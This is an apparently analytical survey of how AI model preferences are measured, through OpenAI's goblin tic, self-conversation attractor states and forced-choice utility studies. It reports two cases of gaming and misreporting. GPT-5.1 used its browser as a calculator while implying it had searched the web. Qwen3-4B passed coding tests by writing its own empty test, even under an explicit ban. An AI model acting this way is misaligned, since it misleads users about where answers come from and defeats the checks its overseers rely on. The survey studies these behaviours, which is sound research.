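OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit from the first complaints to a reward used in training. Outsiders can count a commercial model's favorite words, but they can't inspect the rewards used to train it, as OpenAI could here.

### From complaints to a reward

In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common, which did not especially alarm OpenAI. Relative to earlier ChatGPT traffic, these increases are factors of 2.75 and 1.52, or log ratios of 1.01 and 0.42 nats.

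Traffic is an imperfect reference because users may ask different things from month to month. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a cleaner comparison that OpenAI also uses. Researchers take real conversations with an older model, stop each one after a user's message, and have the newer model write the next reply. In the paper's study of 20 kinds of misbehavior, changes in the conversations alone would have made some forecasts wrong by a factor of up to about 2.5. A rise by a factor of 2.75 in the use of one rare word was therefore only weak evidence that the model had changed.

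A larger rise came with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the creatures were especially common in replies to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. The system prompt for Nerdy (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) told the model to be a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

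OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reward-training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

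### Seventy-eight times as many goblins

The ecologists' selection ratio works here if the share of goblin mentions stands for use and the share of responses for availability:

| | Nerdy | All other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Share of goblin mentions | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Selection ratio | 26.7 | 0.34 |

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 27 times as often as the average response and about 78 times as often as other responses. If Nerdy's users had received replies like everyone else's, total goblin mentions would have fallen by about 66%.

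Neither ratio measures a departure from the training data, because both compare ChatGPT with itself under different prompts. A base model playing a nerdy mentor would presumably mention goblins more often too. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of training, we need to compare ChatGPT with an earlier model under the same prompt, and OpenAI published a chart that allows a rough calculation. According to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky, 265% in Friendly and 64% in the default, and fell in Efficient and Professional.

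Nerdy's rate therefore grew about 40-fold and the default rate 1.64-fold, so the ratio between them grew about 24-fold. If the 78-fold gap describes GPT-5.4, and the other responses changed about as much as the default ones, the gap under GPT-5.2 was only about threefold. On these figures, the Nerdy prompt itself accounts for a factor of about 3 in the 78-fold gap, and whatever changed between the two models accounts for the remaining factor of about 24.

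None of this shows how common the word "goblin" was. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, complains that OpenAI gave no absolute rates or confidence intervals. After a 40-fold rise, the word would appear in 4% of Nerdy responses if it had started at one in a thousand, but in only 0.004% if it had started at one in a million.

### What the audit adds to the count

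Before OpenAI published the cause, the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected several guesses. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a couple of raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had overemphasized their feedback. Another user suggested that goblins were a safe way for the model to reason about its own tendency to cheat on rewards. Both guesses predict more mentions of goblins, but only the second assumes that the model has something to hide.

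The post also describes questioning the models directly, ten times per question. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 always answered "giraffe". Asked for its favorite word beginning with g and ending with n, it chose "garden" nine times and never "goblin", whereas the older GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times. The post took these results as evidence that the habit was not a side effect of training on human ratings, but a note added later said that Alexander seemed to have been right. The questions probably missed the habit because it concerned metaphors and none of them called for one. Counting words in the models' output detected it much better. Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, had meanwhile confirmed from its own traffic that newer GPT models used the creature words more.

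The audit explains the departure without appealing to preferences. Because training rewarded mentions of creatures, goblins would have become more common whether or not the model had anything worth calling a preference, so their frequency doesn't help show whether it did.

The evidence for this cause is good but not conclusive. The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the effect was positive, and it doesn't measure the effect's size. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive, and chance alone would produce at least 16 positive results out of 21 about 1.3% of the time. More seriously, outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was for playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same outputs and scoring them again, but it reports no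 such test.

### How the goblins reached other replies

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also became more common without it. OpenAI tracked samples with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both. A constant tilt would have this effect on a rare word. In deployed models, however, mentions rose 40-fold in the Nerdy personality, rose much less in the default one and fell in the two most businesslike ones. Both findings can be true, since training samples differ from replies to the public. But for anyone applying the criterion, the deployed figures suggest a departure that depends heavily on the prompt.

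OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop helped spread the habit. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs happened to mention creatures. The model then mentioned creatures more often, some of its outputs became examples for later imitation training, and the next model learned the habit from them. When OpenAI searched the imitation data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

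Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the spread in small models. They trained models to put the word "Goblin" in every reply under one system prompt, then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and in 39.4% under the other prompts, where it had not been trained to mention them. A habit that spreads beyond its training setting is therefore poor evidence of a preference, since imitation of the training replies can also produce that spread.

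How far the habit spread varied with the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured how much each prompt shifted the model's internal activations from their usual state, and found that habits learned under prompts that caused larger shifts tended to spread less to other prompts. After training under a prompt called Playful Mentor, goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common under that prompt than under the others, compared with 16.6 points for the helpful assistant prompt. Nerdy was also a playful mentor, which gives some support to the feedback loop, because a habit learned under such a prompt might not have spread far unless outputs containing it had entered more general training data. The comparison is loose, however, because the small models learned by imitation rather than reward.

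Zhao and colleagues also stopped most of the spread by adding a KL penalty for departing from the original model, calculated only when there was no special system prompt. Goblin mentions fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under the other prompts and rose slightly, to 61.0%, under the training prompt.

### Whether a known cause rules out a preference

Even if a faulty reward completely explains the goblins, they could still have been a preference. Everything a model learns has some cause in its training, including Claude's reluctance to let the coin land on the side of the poisoning script. Ducks inherited their tastes, and those tastes are still preferences. If a known cause ruled out a preference, a model could have preferences only as long as its developers did not understand how they had trained it.

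But biologists know more about ducks than where they spend their time. For the goblins, frequency was nearly all the evidence, and the reward now explains it. Any case for a preference has to rest on behavior that the reward does not explain so easily.

The little evidence of that kind does not support the idea that GPT-5.5 likes goblins. Asked whether goblins are good or bad, it answered "bad" all ten times with no system prompt and "good" all ten times under the Codex prompt that bans them. A lasting fondness should not reverse like this, although one-word answers are a crude test.

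The Codex ban would allow a better test. Bogdanovici predicts that a model barred from mentioning goblins will switch to another stylistic marker, but offers no data. OpenAI published a command that removes the ban, so anyone could run GPT-5.5 on the same programming tasks with and without the ban and count substitutes that are not creatures, such as "haunted" files and "cursed" functions. As in the test proposed for "nuanced", the comparison would need a reference, here GPT-5.2, and an unrelated ban as a control. Until someone runs this test, it seems right to call the behavior a habit.

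### A reference that moves

The feedback loop also causes trouble for the reference distribution. Suppose that people mention goblins in one reply in 10,000, and that training by reward triples whatever rate a model learned from its fine-tuning data. People wrote all the fine-tuning data for the first model. For each later model, half of the data comes from people and half from the model before it. Developers remove the reward before training the fourth model but leave its data unfiltered. The rates below are per 10,000 replies, and the departures are in nats:

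| Model | Rate in fine-tuning data | Rate in replies | Departure from human text | Departure from fine-tuning data | Departure from previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 2.35 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 1.75 | 0 | −0.60 |

The reward never gets stronger, but mentions of goblins become more frequent because each model starts from a higher rate. The fourth model mentions them nearly six times as often as people do, exactly as often as its fine-tuning data does, and a little over half as often as the previous model. By the criterion, the model has a preference for goblins, no preference, or a preference against them, depending on which of these rates it is compared with.

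GPT-5.5 may be in a similar position. It never had a Nerdy personality in deployment, but it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. If its imitation data already mentioned them that often, GPT-5.5 predicted that data well and hardly departed from it. OpenAI does not say how common the words were in the data, so nobody outside the company can calculate the departure.

It would be strange if a preference could disappear because a developer had copied its results into the training data, since a user would see the same goblins either way. A researcher can avoid this by using a fixed reference from before the habit began, as the studies of research abstracts did with papers from before chat models were common. A new base model won't always work as the reference, because its training text may include replies from older chat models and many jokes about goblins. But a fixed reference can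 show only that the habit began somewhere in a line of models, not whether the latest one learned it by reward or by copying.

### The browser used as a calculator

GPT-5.1 had a second habit, which OpenAI called calculator hacking. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. In a passage quoted by Jayjader, a forum user, OpenAI traces this habit to a bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool in training, and says the habit accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior after release. OpenAI still checked for it in the safety report on GPT-5.4.

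The two habits have the same kind of cause, a reward that favored something its designers had not intended. That cause gives no more support to the idea that calculator hacking had a motive behind it than to the idea that GPT-5.1 was fond of goblins. Calculator hacking looks far more like the work of an agent with a motive because it resembles an employee faking research. It matters more because it misleads users about where an answer came from.

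Using a browser tool as a calculator and pretending to have searched is also harder to fit into the criterion. People have written about goblins for centuries, so human text provides a baseline for how often they are mentioned. No comparable body of text exists for the calculator behavior, so the practical reference is an earlier model with the same tools.

Habits like this can survive a direct prohibition. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model pass by writing its own empty test. The model never did this before training, and afterwards it did so in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade it. The departure was very persistent, but the model was repeating the trick it had learned, and the researchers did not close the loophole to see whether it would look for another.

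Calculator hacking also shows how much a measured departure can depend on the setting. Williams and colleagues replayed older conversations with GPT-5.4 and forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns. The real rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high, so the replays underestimated the habit by about 3 nats. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that did not behave as they do in deployment.

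## Models left to talk to themselves

OpenAI's goblins appeared in replies to users, whose questions partly determine what a model writes about. To remove that influence, researchers have two copies of the same model talk to each other. Each copy receives the other's messages as if a user had sent them. The conversation starts with a short prompt, something like "You have complete freedom", and runs for a set number of turns, often 30.

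An attractor state is a theme or pattern that a model's long conversations tend to converge on. When a model talks to itself, only the model chooses the topic, which is a reason to apply the departure criterion to these conversations. But each message also becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a tendency too slight to notice in a single reply can come to dominate the conversation.

### Claude's "spiritual bliss"

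The best-known case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic found that in 90% to 100% of open-ended conversations between two copies of the model, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence, then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had moved to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or messages of blank space. In an analysis of 200 transcripts, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

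The state also appeared in automated safety tests that gave Claude a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these interactions reached it within 50 turns. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish about their experiments at Anthropic, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, says that even conversations that began as adversarial could end this way. Bowman and Fish say the copies usually discuss whatever they were given until they reach a natural stopping point, then express gratitude for the discussion and continue into bliss.

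In one variation, the copies could end the conversation whenever they liked. They did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically without reaching the bliss stage. If Claude had been aiming for bliss, it gave up most of the time it had to get there. This isn't conclusive, because the option to leave may itself have suggested leaving, but it is the closest these experiments come to letting an animal walk away from a resource.

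Later Claude models discuss different topics and end their conversations differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports on 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centered on uncertainty about its own experience. The bliss ending occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.6 mostly finished by exchanging single emoji, while 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end.

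Anthropic says these patterns reveal distinct "personalities", but leaves open whether they are more than trained habits of style. It also reports that the copies sometimes invent a small task to do together, then drop it within a few turns. This is evidence against seeing the conversations as the work of an agent with a goal.

### GPT-5.2 builds systems

In early 2026, an informal survey tried the same setup on models from several companies. Each model had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and talked to itself for 30 turns from each of five open-ended prompts. The endings were roughly consistent across prompts but differed between models. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drew up plans and protocols, numbered the versions and asked each other for specifications. xAI's Grok ended up producing word salad. Several models got stuck saying goodbye, trading farewells for about a dozen turns.

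GPT-5.2 got stuck even when it was given a topic. Asked to talk about climbing, its copies began with the usual questions about bouldering and indoor gyms, moved on to why gyms grade their routes differently, and started drafting a sentence to explain this to a stranger. They then repeated versions of that sentence to each other until the conversation ended. They seem to have treated small talk as an engineering task, but one commenter pointed out that climbers often complain about grades, so at least part of the conversation is what one would expect from the training data.

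Five conversations per model is a small sample, and the conversations are less independent than they seem because fine-tuned models tend to open in nearly the same way each time. The prompts may not be neutral either. Another commenter thought them "vaguely hippie-ish" and suggested a clinical alternative that tells the models they are in a test. wyatt_walls noticed that copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to know from the start that they were two AIs, and asked whether those runs had used a different system prompt. That matters because people have written many stories in which two machines meet, and the machines rarely discuss everyday subjects. A base model told that two AIs are talking freely might well start with consciousness too.

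The persona also affects where these conversations go. A commenter who connected two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o got long bulleted advice about stakeholder engagement. When one copy instead had a mystical persona that GPT-4o users sometimes encounter, the other copy, which didn't have it, joined in with hymns to stillness. One network can evidently have more than one attractor, so a preference found this way may belong to the persona rather than the network.

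### How a small bias grows

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander compares the bliss state to what happened when people asked ChatGPT to reproduce an image, then to reproduce the result, and so on. After many rounds, everyone in the image had become a grotesque caricature of a Black person. Alexander suggests that the model had a very slight bias toward adding diversity, whose effect was too small to see in one image but built up with every round. In the same way, Claude might lean slightly toward spiritual talk because its training gave it the character of someone warm, open-minded and curious, who is "kind of a hippie". Such a model will stay on topic when asked about flatworm genetics, but will drift toward spiritual talk when it has only its own output to build on.

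Suppose a theme starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each turn multiplies the odds by 1.2 because each copy responds to what the other wrote by favoring the theme slightly more. After n turns the odds are 1.2ⁿ/99. The odds become even once 1.2ⁿ reaches 99, which takes log 99/log 1.2, or about 25 turns.

| Factor per turn | Probability after one turn | Probability after 30 turns | Turns to reach even odds |
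|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0% | 1% | never |
| 1.05 | 1.05% | 4% | 94 |
| 1.10 | 1.1% | 15% | 48 |
| 1.20 | 1.2% | 71% | 25 |
| 1.50 | 1.5% | over 99.9% | 11 |

A factor of 1.2 would be hard to detect in single replies, because a researcher would need more than 40,000 from each of two models to reliably tell 1.2% from 1%. After 30 turns of conversation, a handful of transcripts would be enough. Self-conversation can therefore reveal very small biases, but it is a very poor way to judge their size. Factors of 1.2 and 1.05 would produce a gap about as large as the one between Sonnet 4 (72%) and Opus 4.6 (under 5%), even though that gap looks like a complete change of character.

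Under the departure criterion, each turn adds log 1.2, or 0.18 nats, to the log odds, and 25 turns add up to 4.6 nats. The measured departure depends on how the reference is run. If a base model holds its own conversation from the same opening, the comparison shows the accumulated 4.6 nats. If it instead continues Claude's transcript from turn 25, it will probably keep the same blissful tone, and the departure on that turn may be close to zero. The same problem arose with the condors, which hardly selected grassland within their home ranges but might have chosen those ranges for their grassland.

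A theme can also come to dominate a conversation because it is hard to leave. If a conversation has a 5% chance on each turn of moving into farewells and a 1% chance of moving out again, it has a 70% chance of being in farewells after 30 turns. This can happen without either copy liking goodbyes, as long as the natural reply to a goodbye is another one.

In Anthropic's sample transcripts, the copies of Claude Opus 4 ask about each other's experience in their first messages, before any theme has had time to amplify. The model's interest in consciousness must therefore have been strong from the start, at least when it had been told to do as it liked. Amplification is needed only to explain the later shift from philosophy to bliss.

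Bowman thinks Alexander's account is about right. Fish is less satisfied, because if talk of consciousness only reinforced itself, the philosophy should keep getting deeper. The conversations instead move from philosophy to manic joy and then to near silence. Compounding could still produce these phases if several tendencies grew at different rates, since a rare theme that grows quickly will eventually overtake a common one that grows slowly. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, a forum post, suggests as candidates that each turn might make the conversation simpler, more about itself, more certain or harder to contradict. "Everything is one" has most of these qualities. But an account with several adjustable growth rates can fit almost any sequence of phases, so someone would have to measure the rates to test it.

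### Forbidden habits that returned

In one of the survey's runs, a new system prompt told GPT-5.2 to have a natural conversation and avoid its usual protocols, frameworks, version numbers, code, decision trees, stress-testing of ideas and heavy formatting. The copies began by discussing why busy days can feel unsatisfying. By turn 22 they had built a branching procedure in which the other party picks one word from each of two lists and receives a ten-minute task. The last message gave rules for writing a rough paragraph, including what to name the file.

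This looks like the compensation that the strictest version of the criterion requires, with plain sentences in place of the banned formats.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because compounding would bring the habit back even without a goal. If the ban cuts the starting odds of system-building to a tenth but the odds still grow by a factor of 1.2 each turn, the habit returns about 13 turns later than it otherwise would (log 10/log 1.2). The instructions were also at the top of the transcript, and may have had less effect as it grew longer. And the ban named every forbidden thing, which could have kept those things coming up.

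In three further runs, the copies were under the same ban and were told to talk about climbing. They stayed on the subject throughout but became highly technical, explaining how a slipping foot overloads a hand and what to adjust first. The survey treats this as the same engineering habit in another form. That may be so, but a reader who is told to look for engineering will find it in any detailed talk about climbing technique. Nobody ran another company's model under the same instructions, or GPT-5.2 under an equally long ban on something unrelated, so we don't know how much of the effect is specific to GPT-5.2 and its habit.

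### Back to the base model

The survey's own tentative theory is that a long conversation with no user is unlike anything in fine-tuning, so the training that made the model an assistant may have less influence, and the model may start repeating itself as base models do. On this theory, the repetition would have little to do with the model's tastes.

Base models often fall into repetition when left to talk to each other. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected the base versions of Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 without giving them instructions. They started 50 conversations with sentences from novels, news, Wikipedia and other sources. Within 25 exchanges, 35 had become repetitive. One began with a remark about train stations at night, moved to coffee shops, and ended in a list of local places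 the writer likes to go, from the grocery store to the auto parts store.

The setup made loops likely because each model wrote at most 50 tokens at a time in response to the other's latest output, at a temperature of only 0.7. But models seem to copy in general. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports that models often match the style of a conversation more closely than people do, and that base models generally adapt to it more than their fine-tuned versions.

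A loop by itself is weak evidence of preference, because the base model used as the reference loops too. Maiti and colleagues report that conversations converged whatever kind of sentence they started from, but they don't report a shared theme. Claude Opus 4, in contrast, reached the theme of cosmic unity from many openings, and GPT-5.2 reached protocols. Comparing a model with the base model therefore probably cancels out the repetition but not the theme.

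The survey tested the theory by having copies of OLMo's public checkpoints talk to each other. Early in imitation training, the copies repeated bullet points about being helpful, followed by longer and longer chains of postscripts. At step 6,000, all five conversations ended up repeating two messages word for word. Training on preference pairs made the conversations varied again, and they included programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot advanced. They stayed varied early in reward training, with topics such as physics and bioluminescent squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had been reduced to leaf emoji and remarks about listening and waiting.

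This fits the theory only in part. If repetition came from the base model, it should have been worst at the start of fine-tuning and then faded, but it was worst in the middle. The calm also appeared late in training rather than early. The survey found no single attractor for OLMo, whose finished models talked about varied subjects with some farewell loops. These patterns are uncertain because there were only five conversations per checkpoint. A commenter measured repetition by how far each file of conversations could be compressed, and four files labeled with the same early checkpoint ranged from 17-fold to 54-fold. The most useful comparison, the OLMo base model under the same prompts, is missing.

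### Which models pull others along

If an attractor arises only because a model is echoing itself, it should disappear when the model talks to a different one. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) paired seven models with themselves and with each other in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They represented each message's meaning numerically, subtracted the average for the topic, and compared where the conversations ended.

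When models talked to themselves, each drifted toward its own region. The same happened when both copies had a neutral role instead of opposite sides, and when selected debates were repeated with new random seeds. But the separation score that Ko and Geiping report is poor evidence that the regions are separate. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread of one model's endings around their own average, and they read any value above 1 as separation. The score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance always includes that spread. Two models with identical distributions of endings would score 2, and four of the eight models in the table scored less than that.

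The behavior itself is more convincing. A judge model rated from 0 to 1 how much each message commented on the conversation. Claude Haiku averaged 0.331 when talking to itself, and the next-highest model averaged 0.116. Other models also commented on the conversation more when talking to Haiku than when talking to themselves. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 instead made their partners more flattering.

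To measure influence, Ko and Geiping gave each model a pull score. It is 0 if the model ends where it does with a copy of itself, and 1 if it ends where its partner does with a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266, the lowest of any model. Haiku's partners may have influenced it even less than that score suggests. The score uses the model's ending with its own copy both as the starting point for measuring movement and as one end of the line toward the partner, so random variation in that ending looks like movement toward the partner. If the squared distance between two models' typical endings were twice the random variance of each, a model unaffected by its partner would still score about 0.25.

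A theme that a model keeps returning to, even with a partner that has other habits, is harder to dismiss as an echo. By this measure, Haiku's self-commentary is a better candidate for a preference than anything GPT-4.1 nano does. The debates also show that not all leanings compound, since some level off. Without assigned sides, the models settled at different levels of support for the statements under debate, but did not push each other to ever more extreme positions.

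### Freedom or potato chips

One commenter on the survey made a good case that these conversations may show what a model prefers. No user is steering, so the model can take the conversation almost anywhere, and perhaps it ends up where it likes to be. On this view, GPT-5.2 builds systems because it likes building systems.

The reply compared the model to a person eating a bowl of potato chips. Each chip leads to the next until the bowl is empty, even though the person is full and would say so if they stopped to think. A series of local impulses can end somewhere nobody would have chosen. The comparison closely fits the compounding calculation, since in both cases the pull exists only from one step to the next. It also suggests interrupting the process to ask whether to continue. Anthropic's exit option came close to this test, and Claude stopped at turn seven.

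Asking for the model's opinion afterwards is less useful. When Claude Opus 4 was shown its own transcripts, it described them as joyous and thought such conversations should continue. A commenter on *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* took this as near proof of a preference. Someone correctly replied that calling a state joyous is different from steering toward it, and that Claude could probably be brought to praise many other states in the same words. The same person added that when Claude chooses between tasks, it favors ones like designing a cheap water filter for poor areas, so a conversation driven by its preferences should be about water filters. This objection is weaker because nobody in the conversation needs a filter. The post itself suggests that bliss may be what remains when there is no user to help.

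The same discussion included the argument that the dynamics of conversation alone can't explain bliss, because every model would then reach it, and GPT models reportedly drifted toward mathematics. But the same dynamics would also lead models with different small biases to different topics. The differences between models show only that training gave each one its own leanings, which most people already accept.

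These experiments lack a human comparison. Commenters wondered what two people would talk about if they lay in sensory deprivation tanks with only a radio link, or sat in neighboring cells for a month. They would probably tell their best stories, argue a little and fall into routines. One commenter thought that hunger, thirst and the need for sleep would keep making them change the subject. A language model has no such needs, so its conversations may settle into a pattern because nothing interrupts them, whether or not the model likes that pattern.

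### Controls that would separate the readings

The first control is to run the base model in the same setup and at the same temperature, with a prompt written as the transcript of two AIs who are free to discuss anything. If it also drifts into bliss or protocols, the theme comes from the genre. If it loops without a common theme, the genre explains the loops but not the theme. Researchers could also give the base model the fine-tuned model's transcripts and compare the two models' probabilities turn by turn. That would directly measure the factor by which fine-tuning changes the probability of each turn, which otherwise has to be guessed from how the conversation ends.

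Interrupting the conversation would show how strongly the model is drawn to the spiritual theme at any moment. At turn 20, the experimenter could delete the history and start the copies talking about soup. If the theme grew only by compounding from 1%, it would reach only about 2.5% five turns later, while a model with a strong taste for it should return to it much sooner. Deleting the history matters because 20 turns of spiritual talk in the prompt would draw almost any predictor back to the theme. Running the test with and without the deletion would show how much of the attraction comes from the model and how much from the transcript.

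A third test would let the copies choose on every turn between continuing, changing the subject and stopping, with the order of the options shuffled. A model that prefers the theme should keep choosing to continue once it reaches it. If it changes the subject or stops at the first opportunity, it was probably continuing only because the theme was already in front of it. For GPT-5.2's engineering theme, the test should repeat the ban every few turns so that its effect doesn't fade, and put another model under the same ban for comparison.

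These tests require few resources, and the first needs only an open model family such as OLMo. Until someone runs them, the bliss state and GPT-5.2's protocols are good evidence that each model has a consistent lean, but they don't reliably show how strong it is. Asking for a single open-ended essay instead would avoid the compounding between turns, but would lose the sensitivity that makes these conversations useful.

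## Preferences measured by forced choice

In a forced-choice test, a researcher shows a model two tasks or two states of the world, makes it pick one, and repeats this over hundreds or thousands of pairs. A small bias cannot compound within a single choice. This resembles trials in which an experimenter offers an animal two things in equal amounts. The forced-choice method assumes a reference distribution, though it appears not to need one.

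### From choices to scores

Researchers summarize the choices by estimating a score for each option, called a utility. Under the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing option i over option j is

P(i over j) = exp(uᵢ) / [exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)]

The log odds of choosing option i over option j are therefore uᵢ − uⱼ. Only differences between scores matter, so the researcher can set one score to zero.

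Suppose a model picks writing a metaphor over sorting a list 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), and sorting a list over filling in a tax form 60% of the time (1.5 to 1). If the tax form's score is set to zero, sorting scores 0.41 and the metaphor 1.50. These scores predict that the model will pick the metaphor over the tax form, a pair the researcher hasn't tested yet, 82% of the time (4.5 to 1). If it does so only 40% of the time, no set of scores will fit all three results. With 500 options there are 124,750 pairs but only 499 free scores, so a good fit is evidence of a consistent pattern in the model's choices.

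Many models also favor whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. The usual remedy is to vary the order and add a constant α for position:

log odds of choosing the first option = u(first) − u(second) + α

If the reference picks each option half the time, the difference uᵢ − uⱼ equals the λ of the departure criterion, so a fitted utility measures departure from a coin flip. A coin flip is an odd reference for a model trained on a great deal of text about what people like.

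### Coherence that rises with capability

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 chat models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". (The fitting method also let each score vary randomly around its average, which gives a curve much like Bradley–Terry's.)

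Fitted scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% of triplets in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

The fall in cycles is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because cycles also become rarer when a model only becomes more decisive. If three options have scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 and a researcher samples one choice per pair, the choices form a cycle 22% of the time. Multiplying the scores by five lowers this to 3%, although the ranking stays the same.

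The study's most quoted numbers are its exchange rates. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these rates by fitting the utility of saving N lives as a log N + b for each country. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate is exp[(b₁ − b₂)/a]. A slight tendency to choose one country over the other can therefore produce a very large exchange rate when a is small, meaning that the model barely responds to the number of lives. Suppose a model picks one country over another 58% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal, a gap of 0.33 in Bradley–Terry score. If doubling the number of lives adds only 0.1 to the score, the exchange rate is about 10 to 1.

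A model with coherent values that picks A over B should also pick an improved version of A over B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), using 100 outcomes from the same collection. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, then compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. The model's rate of choosing the outcome should never fall as the outcome improves. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 met this condition in only 41.3% of cases, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini met it in 54.1%. Reasoning raised the figures to 58.6% and 74.3%. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the sequence counts as a failure, but it was applied to both models and the larger one still scored lower.

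### Twenty models that did the work they chose

A model that says it would prefer a parrot is making a hypothetical choice, because it won't be given one. Some studies, such as *Alignment Revisited* (2025), use more concrete scenarios, but the choices are still hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models from ten companies pick a task and then do it.

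One experiment had models choose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). At the same output length, most models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the more capable ones showed a larger gap (r = 0.83). The trend was less clear among the nine that never do (r = 0.58, p = 0.10).

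Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but the model may instead be avoiding mistakes. Sorting a list has a right answer, unlike writing a metaphor, and every extra item is another chance to get it wrong. A model that handles each item correctly 99% of the time will sort 80 items without a mistake in 45% of attempts, and 160 items in only 20%. If reward training had taught a model to be right, it would avoid the longer lists whether or not it found them dull. Offering tedious tasks that are impossible to get wrong, such as copying a word many times, would help separate the two explanations.

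In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The study reports preferences in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. The scores below are averages over the models, with the other measured features of the question held constant:

| Feature of the question | Elo points | Chance of choosing it over an otherwise equal question without the feature |
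|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| High risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |

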